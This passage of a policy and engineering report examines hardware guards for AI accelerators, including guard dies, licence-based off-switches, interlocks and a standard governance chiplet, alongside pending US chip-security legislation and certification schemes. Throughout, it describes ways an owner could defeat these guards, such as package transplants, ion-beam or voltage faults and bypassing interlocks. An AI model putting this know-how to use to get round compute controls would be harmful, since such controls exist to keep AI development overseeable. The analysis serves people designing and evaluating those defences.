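Moving a whole package from one board to another is much easier, and companies do it at scale. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes a factory where robotic arms take the GPU packages and memory off gaming cards, and machines solder them onto new server boards. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen small companies repair NVIDIA's AI chips, mostly H100s. One handles up to 500 a month and charges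 $1,400 to $2,800 each. The companies repair circuit boards, diagnose and fix memory faults, and replace broken parts. The H100's memory is inside the package, but the report doesn't mention anyone exchanging dies inside it, and no public account appears to describe such an exchange for any finished AI accelerator.

Moving a package to a new board also moves its guard die, so the binding between the guard die and the compute dies stays intact. A guard elsewhere on the old board, such as a network card, stays behind. Companies that already transplant packages by the thousand would need no new skill to escape that guard.

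### Pairing keys at assembly

The simplest form of binding happens at the packager, where the guard and each compute die store each other's public keys in fuses. They authenticate each other at every start-up, and a compute die stays off unless it authenticates its own guard. A genuine guard from another package fails because it has the wrong key.

If the check happens only at start-up, the owner can let it succeed and then disconnect the guard die. Pairing also has no effect on traffic that doesn't pass through the guard die.

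### Demanding fresh permission

A compute die can repeat the check while it works. It generates a random number n, and the guard returns

s = Sign(sk, n ‖ W),

where W is an amount of work. The compute die adds W to an allowance, subtracts from it as it computes, and stops at zero. An owner who removes the guard gains only the remaining allowance.

Licences from outside the package can work the same way. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence state a minimum firmware version, so that an owner can't stay on old rules indefinitely. An owner with a three-month licence could still delay a new rule for up to three months. They also warn that if the meter counts clock cycles instead of time, an owner could leave chips idle and save the allowance for later.

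A permission check alone moves the weak point from the guard into the compute die. Somewhere in that die, the result of the signature check becomes a signal that means run or stop. An owner who forces the signal to "run", with an ion beam, a voltage fault or altered firmware, no longer needs the guard. Even excellent tamper sensors in the guard wouldn't prevent this, because they don't protect the compute die. The voltage attack on AMD's Epyc worked this way, by making one check accept the wrong key. Putting the check in fixed circuits instead of firmware rules out the cheapest version of the attack, but an owner can still target the single circuit that carries the result.

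### Giving the guard something the compute dies need

The guard die can supply something the compute die needs to operate, instead of a yes-or-no signal. Forcing a signal to "run" doesn't help the owner if the compute die still lacks that input.

The easiest thing for the guard to withhold is secret data, such as the key to the compute dies' encrypted firmware or to the tuning values their circuits depend on. But shared firmware is as weak here as it was with a PUF enclosure, because one leaked copy can be used on every accelerator. Encrypting it differently for each package doesn't help, because the decrypted contents are identical. If getting one copy cost $1 million, that would be $10 per accelerator for an owner with 100,000 of them. The firmware's secrecy would then no longer protect anything, though the owner would still have to make the compute dies accept the copy.

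Data that differs between packages is better. Calibration values for one die's circuits would be useless on another, so the owner would have to extract or measure them again for each die.

Hardware that performs a function is harder to copy than data. If the guard die contains the package's I/O circuits, for example, the owner has to design and manufacture a substitute that runs at the same speed. Petrie and Aarne think future memory stacks with built-in processors are a promising place for a guard, because HBM is difficult to make and every leading accelerator needs it. But Rubin has eight stacks, and if only one contained a guard, the owner could try to run the package on the other seven. The compute dies would therefore have to reject any stack without a guard.

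### Putting the guard on the data path

Petrie and Aarne call a guard an interlock if all data and instructions must pass through it to enter the accelerator. The interlock could be a block on the compute die, a chiplet beside it, part of the memory, or a separate device that relays network traffic. It can treat the accelerator as a black box, which avoids the need to trust or understand the compute die's internal design.

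The interlock's position determines how fast it must be and what traffic it can miss. A current network card carries 100 GB/s, about a thirtieth of the traffic between an H100 and its memory. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, since other companies can supply a replacement and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary. But the GPUs within a rack communicate over NVLink, which bypasses the network card, so a rack of 72 Rubin packages could train a model together without the card handling any of the traffic between them. An interlock inside the Rubin package would have to be in both I/O chiplets, because one connects to the CPU and the other to the rest of the rack.

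An interlock can monitor a compute die's traffic but not its arithmetic, so to count operations it needs the die's own counters, the program the die was given, or the die's power draw. The guard could also repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guard to be fast enough to check one of the 192 processing units they count in NVIDIA's Blackwell, which takes about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

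The owner can still try to bypass the interlock through a test port or by joining cut wires on either side of it. To prevent this, the compute die should accept only traffic encrypted with a key it shares with its guard die. Nabeel and colleagues propose an active interposer that goes further, because its wiring also carries all outside communication. Ansari points out that an enclosed guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much passing all the traffic through one would reduce performance.

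### Making the key depend on the package

The dies can also derive a key from the whole assembly:

K = KDF(g ‖ c ‖ p),

where g is a secret in the guard, c is a secret in the compute die, and p comes from a PUF in the enclosure or coating. Replacing the guard changes g, and opening the package changes p. In either case K is gone, along with everything encrypted under it.

As with erasing keys, this stops the owner only if the compute dies can't work without what K protects, so it works best when K protects data that is essential and different in each package. An attacker might still read the PUF's secret while the device is using it. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that reaching the wires that carry the secret would destroy the PUF.

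The table shows which attacks each method should stop. The entries are judgements based on how the methods work, because no published test covers an accelerator.

| Method | Removal | Replacement | Imitation | Bypass | Replaced firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys paired at assembly | From the next start-up | Yes | Unless the key leaks | No | No |
| Fresh permission | When the allowance runs out | Yes | Unless the key leaks | No | Only if fixed circuits do the check |
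| Secret firmware | Until one copy leaks | Until one copy leaks | Until one copy leaks | No | No |
| Essential function | Yes | Unless the owner can make an equivalent die | As for replacement | Only where the work needs the function | Partly, as the guard can still withhold the function |
| Interlock with paired keys | Yes | Yes | Unless the key leaks | If no other route exists | Partly, as the guard still controls the traffic |
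| Key from the intact package | Yes | Yes | Unless someone reads the key in use | If it requires opening the package | No |

No single method defends against all five attacks. An interlock with paired keys comes closest. Requiring fresh permission as well, checked by fixed circuits, would cover much of what the interlock misses, but the combination still depends on a few circuits in each compute die.

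### Thousands of checks in the compute logic

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes making those few circuits thousands. The design dates from September 2025 and nobody has built it. Small security blocks sit throughout the compute die, and each controls some simple but necessary piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. A block works as follows:

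1. When the power comes on, its usage allowance is zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to an outside authoriser, probably through the owner.
3. The authoriser signs the number and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

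A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 gates, or some 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of the H100, the share is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

This figure is a share of the transistors, not a measured area, and it leaves out the wiring that carries numbers and licences around the die.

The blocks contain no secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading them. A voltage fault would have to succeed in thousands of separate circuits. Someone editing the blocks with an ion beam, with a 99.9% chance of success on each, would defeat all 10,000 on about one chip in 22,000. But the owner may not need to defeat every block. Petrie refers in one place to defeating every block and in another to defeating the majority. At that success rate, the edits would fail on about ten blocks in an average chip, and makers often sell accelerators with some faulty units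 switched off. Whether the chip would still be useful depends on what those ten blocks control.

A flaw common to all the blocks would be worse, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. One uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, up to half the bits are known. Petrie estimates that an attacker would then have to guess 25 bits, which takes about a year at one guess per second. That seems too optimistic. If the block picks a new set of 50 after each failure, some sets will contain far more known bits than others, and the chance of success per attempt is

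(½ × 1 + ½ × ½)⁵⁰ = 0.75⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million.

At one or two seconds per attempt, that takes three to six weeks, about as long as a one-month licence lasts. More secret bits would fix this.

Petrie writes about a single chip and doesn't discuss packages with several compute dies, except to suggest that some blocks could go in the logic layers of memory stacks. Every compute die would need its own blocks. If one of Rubin's two compute dies had none, the owner could use that die alone, since the two can apparently operate independently. Putting 10,000 blocks in each would take 0.24% of Rubin's 336 billion transistors, so the overhead is no larger than on a single-die chip. But every company supplying a compute die would have to include the blocks, and someone would have to inspect each design to confirm that no useful path bypasses them.

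In return, the blocks remove the need to bind the compute dies to a separate guard. Anything that carries the numbers and licences can be untrusted, including a guard die. But the main design doesn't identify chips, because a random number doesn't show which chip produced it. A licensed company could therefore submit numbers from smuggled chips and leave its own chips idle. The authoriser would control the total amount of computing but not where it happens. Location checks and workload attestation would still need a die with its own key, and that die would have to be bound to the compute dies.

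Ansari classes the off-switches as requiring research and development, and notes that the blocks have no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

### What binding costs

Binding dies too early wastes them. If a factory pairs each guard with two compute dies before assembly and 1% of each type then fail, about 3% of the sets will be incomplete, and the good dies in them will need new partners. *DT-MATCH* (2026) adds that a tested chiplet may be usable with one neighbour but not another, because each interface has its own defects and spare connections. The packager should therefore choose partners freely and write the keys only after the assembled package has passed its tests.

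Binding a compute die to a guard die in the same package does little harm to repair, since replacing a die in a finished package is rarely practical. Binding makes repair harder when the guard is a separate part that can fail and need replacing. Someone must then be able to pair the accelerator with a new guard, and anyone who can do that can also pair it with a fake one. A safer procedure would require a signed order that names both parts and works only once. Independent repair shops couldn't issue these orders, which would hinder the trade in banned chips but also leave lawful owners dependent on the maker.

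Losing the authoriser's key would eventually stop every chip, and a thief who copied it could license any number of them. Petrie suggests splitting control among several parties. If any three of five keys are enough to license a chip and each has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing control is about 1 in 100,000. Requiring all five would make theft harder but raise that chance to 5%. A stolen key is difficult to revoke when the public key is part of the chip's wiring. Petrie would limit the damage by giving each batch of chips a different key, but changing the wiring means making at least one new mask.

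Honest owners also face wrongful shutdowns. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop work at once, and satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. A power cut is harder to handle because it resets every allowance to zero. A site with 10,000 packages of 20,000 blocks each would need 200 million new signatures before it could restart. A service producing 100,000 signatures a second would take 33 minutes. The random numbers are also a problem for data centres that restrict outgoing data. Petrie puts them at about 10 kB per chip, but 10,000 numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kB.

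The authoriser could also refuse a licence for political reasons, and Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one party this power. Petrie and Aarne suggest a basic level of performance that nobody can revoke. If this level is too high, the limit means little. If someone later finds a security flaw at this level, the maker can't fix it without the owner's cooperation.

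## Whether one standard governance chiplet could serve all AI accelerators

Binding can make compute dies depend on a guard die, but if every accelerator maker designs its own guard die, inspectors must examine each design separately. A shared guarantee processor would reduce that work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an open-source, standardised processor that sits between an AI chip and the outside world. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set its rules. Petrie and Aarne list a separate chiplet as one way to add the processor to future accelerators. One factory could then make the same die for packages from several companies.

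### What the chiplet would need

| Need | Purpose | Difficulty for a separate die |
|---|---|---|
| Workload data | To check what the accelerator ran | The compute die has to supply the data or route it through the chiplet |
| Clock | To date records and expire licences | It has to keep time when the owner cuts the power |
| Random numbers | To make keys and fresh challenges | The owner can disturb the supply to make them predictable |
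| Private key | To sign reports | The owner can attack the die for years |
| Update check | To accept new rules only from the right parties | The parties have to agree on who holds the signing keys |
| Power to halt | To enforce a limit | The compute die has to obey |

Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if k of n named parties have signed it, with a higher k for bigger changes. If five states hold keys and new rules need four signatures, any two states can block new rules, including an urgent security fix. An update can also change who approves later updates, so four states could remove the fifth unless permanent code prevents it.

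The chiplets also have to understand one another. Training spreads over many accelerators, so a limit on training compute requires their guarantee processors to combine their counts, and a simple running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it reports 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each accelerator:

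1. At the start, each guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. Whenever its accelerator sends data to another, it sends its whole list of counts first.
3. The receiver adds any new accelerators to its list. For the others, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

A list of a million accelerators takes about 30 MB, which a 100 GB/s network card can send in 0.3 milliseconds. An owner might still take a half-trained model out of the cluster and bring it back disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect incoming data, or that the processors accept it only after a long delay. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations and the delay were three months, an owner would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ by chaining runs together.

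The added cost has to be low enough for AI developers to accept. Petrie and Aarne guess that it becomes a significant burden at about 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if the hardware has high-level support.

### What a UCIe port would provide

UCIe would give the chiplet a standard electrical connection to its neighbours and ways to authenticate them and exchange management messages. One version of the die might still not fit every package, because UCIe connections have a wider pitch on an ordinary substrate than on an interposer.

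UCIe doesn't define the meaning of all the traffic it carries. In streaming mode each vendor chooses its own protocol, so a governance chiplet could receive a stream of bytes with no way to distinguish model weights from user data or instructions. A compute die with a UCIe port will stop on the chiplet's command only if the vendor designs it to. Accelerator makers would have to agree separately on a common way to describe workloads, a message that grants permission to compute, and what a compute die does when permission runs out.

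Describing a workload takes little bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs ten kernels (small programs sent to it) a second and that each takes 1 kB to describe. UCIe's slow sideband could carry 10,000 times as much. But the descriptions come from the accelerator or its host CPU, which the chiplet is supposed to be checking. To check the descriptions, the chiplet has to sample data from memory and repeat some of the calculations. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory directly, but its confidential computing mode blocked this when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. They warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify what such a device reads, because the data passes through several components on the way.

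Leading accelerators join their main dies with proprietary links. NVIDIA's Rubin uses NV-HBI, and AMD's MI300X uses a version of Infinity Fabric. A maker could add a UCIe port for the guarantee chiplet and keep its own link between the compute dies, but the chiplet would have no access to traffic on that link. The memory interface is more uniform, since all leading accelerators use HBM. Petrie and Aarne expect a guarantee processor inside a memory stack to transfer more easily between accelerator types than one in most other components.

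### OpenTitan and Caliptra as starting points

A standard governance chiplet could reuse existing designs for its security functions. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began in 2022, is a root-of-trust block built into larger data-centre chips. Both already cover secure boot, key storage and attestation. According to Ansari, the flexHEG proposals recommend one or the other so that the public can audit the checking logic.

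Roots of trust lack most governance-specific functions. They don't normally monitor workloads, count operations across a cluster or accept updates from a committee of states. The specification in Petrie and Aarne's roadmap also requires enough storage for months of logs and, for a processor in a network card, AES-GCM encryption at 800 gigabits per second.

The gap in computing power is even larger. Petrie and Aarne's target is 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, although they say less might be enough. Even on the older H100, that share is about 10¹³ operations per second. A small control processor running at 1 GHz and doing one operation per cycle would be 10,000 times too slow. The chiplet would need its own arithmetic unit, or it would have to check far fewer calculations.

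Some of the die also stays closed even when the source code is published, because fuses, noise sources and voltage sensors depend on the factory's process and each manufacturer has to supply its own versions. Petrie and Aarne estimate that studying existing processors would take two to four person-years and designing a suitable open-source block another 10 to 40, which suggests they expect the existing projects to save only part of the work.

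### The case for sharing one design

The best argument for a standard chiplet is that a small, open die is much easier to inspect than an accelerator. At the speed Puschner and colleagues reached on their 28 nm chip, one microscope could image a 20 mm² guarantee chiplet in about a month, while a large compute die would take three years or more. Inspectors would also have the chiplet's source code and, if the foundry agreed, its layout to compare with the images, whereas compute-die makers rarely share either.

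A separate die can also be made in a separate factory, so states that distrust TSMC or NVIDIA could choose another manufacturer, perhaps with an older process, and monitor production there. The compute die's design can stay secret because the chiplet treats that die as a black box. Petrie and Aarne think add-on hardware could be particularly useful in countries that can't buy the newest NVIDIA chips and use other accelerators instead.

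### The case against

A separate guarantee chiplet is easier to detach than a guarantee processor built into the compute die. Smugglers could also divert compute dies before the packager adds the chiplet. This would not work against a built-in processor, because the masks print it on every compute die.

Processors already on the compute die can observe more of its activity than a separate governance chiplet could. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, on each GPU. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which a description cited by Petrie and Aarne says has full access to the GPU, including the memory controllers. With NVIDIA's help, new firmware could add governance functions there without new hardware. But the design is proprietary, so a foreign auditor would struggle to confirm what the firmware does.

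Makers that share a design also share its flaws. Suppose any guarantee processor design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If five makers with equal market shares use the same design, there is a 10% chance that every accelerator is vulnerable. If each maker uses its own design and the flaws are independent, the chance that all five are vulnerable falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is vulnerable rises to 41%. The average share of vulnerable accelerators is 10% either way. An owner needs only enough unrestricted accelerators to train a large model, so a flaw in one big maker's product could be enough. Separate designs therefore protect governance less than they protect an ordinary computer network. If a thorough public audit cut the shared design's chance of a serious flaw to 2%, the shared design would be safer.

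The accelerator maker's consent is harder to replace. Only the designer of the compute die can give the chiplet access to the die's data or make the die stop when its permission expires. NVIDIA would have little commercial reason to redesign its package around a chiplet that it doesn't control. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card as the option for outsiders, but they expect even that project to need substantial cooperation from whoever manages the cards.

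### Processors from rival makers that vote

One way to avoid relying on a single manufacturer is to use three guarantee processors from different factories. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving all three the same instructions, comparing the results and acting on the majority result. The next table gives the chance that trojans could wrongly release or halt the accelerator, assuming each processor independently has a 1% chance of containing one.

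| Rule for letting the accelerator run | Wrongly released | Wrongly halted |
|---|---|---|
| One processor decides | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three agree | 0.0001% | 3% |

A majority vote among three processors protects against both evasion and sabotage better than a single processor does. Requiring all three to agree makes evasion very unlikely but lets any one manufacturer sabotage the accelerator, a risk that Petrie and Aarne acknowledge.

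Voting helps only if the processors fail independently. If all three run the same open-source code, they have the same bugs. The processors also have to agree on the time and exchange random numbers before they can produce identical answers. The compute die still has to count the votes, so an owner with a focused ion beam can attack the vote-counting circuit instead of the processors.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the checks on FPGAs. Auditors can inspect the configuration, and the chip's regular structure may make alterations easier to see. Loading one of several equivalent configurations would make it hard for a trojan's designer to know which circuit to target. However, an owner might find an FPGA easier to read than a fixed chip, since most published laser attacks succeeded on FPGAs.

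### How long deployment would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace accelerators without one in frontier AI development. They add two periods:

- Adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take roughly 1 to 4 years.
- Once the new generation launched, it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old generation to stop being useful for frontier development.

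The second period comes from an Epoch AI analysis of NVIDIA chips, which found that their total computing power was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the accelerators in use at launch would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed, the old accelerators would matter for longer. This is the time until they can no longer compete, though they would keep working after that.

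The estimated period begins when an accelerator maker starts active work. If one had started in December 2026, the period would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The estimate leaves out the time that rival companies and governments would need to agree on a standard. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which is no longer realistic for new silicon. Ansari cites a separate estimate of 5.5 to 8 years for on-chip mechanisms, with 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for wide deployment.

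Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update or add-on component might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. They propose a budget of $10 million to $100 million for a project that doesn't depend on the accelerator makers.

### The April 2026 feasibility ratings

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have functional prototypes or production systems, and "near-term" ones need only engineering work. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to implementation. Several mechanisms appear more than once because their simpler versions are closer to use.

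| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative users; coarse power monitoring; trade data | On-site inspection | Cloud access control; export controls; equipment restrictions; licensing by self-reporting |
| Near-term | Classification of evasive workloads; customer identity checks; location checks in software; chip registries | Attestation using commercial TEEs | Network limits outside the chip; wider controls on chip production |
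| Requires R&D | On-chip metering; tamper-resistant location hardware | Governance-grade workload and remote attestation; proof of training; flexHEG reports | Off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licences |
| Speculative | None | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Network limits on the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

A guarantee chiplet's reporting and halting functions both still need research and development. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it only measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside. The mechanisms ready now mostly depend on cooperative companies or human inspectors.

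Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some of the evidence is out of date. For example, Ansari gives the lack of multi-GPU support as the main limit on confidential computing, but NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic between them. The 2025 attacks on TEEs are a better reason to keep governance-grade attestation in the R&D row.

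### Why rival states might refuse it

A 2025 dispute showed how hard it would be to sell such a chiplet to China. That July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking on exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. In an August blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them, because attackers could exploit any such control. He contrasted them with phone-finding features, which are optional software that the user controls.

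A chiplet that can halt an accelerator on a government's orders is a kill switch in Reber's sense, although an openly declared one. Publishing its design would let Chinese engineers check the chiplet for hidden commands, but not the compute dies beside it. They would also have to confirm that the chiplet in their package matched the published design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The threats they considered included replacement of a die inside the package.

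The flexHEG proposals offer partial answers. Each state could monitor production and publish its own list of the chiplets' public keys, so that others could compare them. Updates could require signatures from both sides. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. These measures suit a treaty better than export controls, under which the United States sets the rules and the buyer has no say in them. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

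### What Congress was considering

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the US Commerce Department to make exporters verify that advanced AI chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March. A week earlier, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

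The committee's text of the Chip Security Act defines a chip security mechanism to cover software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department could choose among these, so the text does not require a new die.

In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version for the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists three acceptable mechanisms and lets Commerce approve others:

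- audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from a US-based company that it still controls all the chips;
- location checks against a trusted server, using secure software or firmware.

Under the amendment, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to report to Congress on the options and a year to issue a final rule. The rule could require companies to report chips that fail a check, including any with signs of tampering. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It covers only data-centre products outside the United States.

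Hardware requirements could come later. Within two years of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including methods of preventing tampering and the cost of defeating them at scale. It could require the stronger mechanisms up to two years after that. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the requirement could come as late as the end of 2030, close to the earliest date in Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

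By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so its requirements could differ from those in earlier versions. Beijing had condemned the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

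The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

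NVIDIA's later actions fit Foster's account. On 30 November, it said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. According to Faisal's report, the requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. NVIDIA's announcement supports the claim that tracking is feasible, but gives little evidence of whether the company could or would add an independent guarantee chiplet.

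### Checks that need no new die

Inspections can begin immediately, and they can confirm that the accelerators are physically present, which no signature can do. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. An owner who knows the date can remove evidence, or borrow accelerators from another site to replace missing ones. Inspecting two suspect sites on the same day, at short notice, would make borrowing much harder.

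Location checks need only a key and suitable firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could check chips worldwide for less than $1 million over several years, including setup and maintenance. That is far less than the chips cost, but the checks locate only the key and don't reveal what the accelerator computes.

Network taps can reveal more about use without relying on the accelerator at all. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. It works in four steps:

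1. The gateway replaces parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that the operator and the inspector generated together. It also evens out the timing of the packets.
2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector.
3. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes.
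4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and repeat the computation there.

If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

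The design requires someone to watch the building for hidden cables and radio links, and the operator to store all the traffic for as long as the agreement specifies. AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice, which complicates the replay. The gateway makes it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building but doesn't prevent the run itself, so a government that planned to use the model there could ignore the gateway.

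| Option | What it can establish | Main way around it | What the accelerator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Which accelerators are on site that day | Moving them between visits | A readable identity |
| Location check | Roughly where a key is | Separating the key from the compute dies | A protected key and firmware |
| Network tap | Whether declared work explains the site's traffic | A hidden connection, or using the results on site | Nothing |
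| Guarantee chiplet | What the accelerator ran, within the chiplet's view | Bypassing the chiplet or exploiting a shared flaw | A compute die designed to cooperate |

Inspections and location checks could provide most of a chiplet's benefit for catching smugglers, and do so years earlier. Taps are better suited to an agreement about training, if both sides accept monitors at their data centres. Neither approach can stop a state that expels the inspectors and disconnects the taps. Only hardware that needs continuing permission to run could stop such a state, and it would have to be in the accelerators before the agreement broke down.

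## Testing the protection and costing an attack

Anyone assessing a maker's claim that a package is secure can ask for a certificate from an outside laboratory. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, covers products that protect cryptographic keys, while Common Criteria, an international scheme, covers almost any kind of security product. Both were developed for products simpler than a multi-die package.

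### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for customers of one of its chips, summarises what each level of physical security requires.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective layer |
| 2 | Materials that show tampering and hide the circuits from view |
| 3 | A hard enclosure that resists probing through its openings and erases unprotected keys when someone tampers with a cover or door |
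| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, and protection against induced faults |

From Level 3 up, the maker must also deal with abnormal voltages and temperatures. At Level 3, the maker can either build in a protective response or have the laboratory test that the keys stay safe. Level 4 requires the built-in response.

The physical tests can be basic. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) lists suitable tools such as utility knives, a rotary tool, dental picks, a hammer and a heat gun. Laboratories can choose others, but the list doesn't include an ion beam or a laser microscope, the tools an owner would need to attack the wiring between dies.

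The applicant also chooses what the certificate covers. NIST has separate guidance for subsystems that occupy only part of a chip, so an accelerator's certificate might cover only one block in its guard die. AMD's guide leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the equipment.

For governance, the larger gap is that FIPS 140-3 is designed to protect keys, so a package could pass at Level 4 even if its compute dies keep running after the keys are erased.

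### Points for effort

Common Criteria laboratories estimate the effort an attack takes, called its attack potential. PSA Certified (2024), a scheme for connected devices, lists the usual five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples and equipment. The laboratory scores each factor and adds up the points. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) gives the bands for smartcards and similar devices. A product whose easiest known attack scores 16 to 20 resists attackers with "basic" potential. The higher bands are "enhanced-basic" (21–24), "moderate" (25–30) and "high" (31 or more).

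For these devices, the laboratory scores an attack twice, once for working it out and once for repeating it on another device. These scores roughly correspond to a fixed cost and a cost per device, but the final rating adds them together. Suppose one attack scores 28 for discovery and 4 for repetition, and another scores 14 and 18. Both total 32 and count as "high", but the first would be far worse for a regulator overseeing 10,000 accelerators because it's easier to repeat. A buyer should therefore ask for both subtotals. The top band also has no upper limit, so a $2 million attack and a $200 million attack could get the same label.

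The method can account for packaging. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has an appendix on rating the removal of a package. But packages with several dies have no established list of requirements, which Common Criteria calls a protection profile. According to DIGITIMES, one existing profile, PP-0117, covers a secure block inside a larger chip. Another, PP-0084, covers security chips such as those in smartcards, and Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) announced a newly certified version in March.

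### The profile for chiplet systems

A profile for whole chiplet packages is now available for download from Secure-IC, a security company owned by Cadence. ICCC's *A Protection Profile for Chiplet Systems* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk scheduled for 29 September, divides the threats into supply-chain attacks and physical attacks between chiplets. Most comments on the drafts asked the authors to justify their requirements. They reached agreement by starting from five things a chiplet system has to do securely: provisioning, ownership transfer, debugging, secure boot and remote attestation.

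No certification body appears to have approved the profile as of early December 2026. After approval, each maker would still have to get its own package evaluated against it. The five tasks don't include making a compute die stop when its guard die is missing. A regulator would have to add that requirement.

### What SL5 asks buyers to put in contracts

Buyers can also write requirements into the purchase contract. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out a preliminary draft for AI companies that need to keep their models from the most capable states. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Contracts for accelerators should specify:

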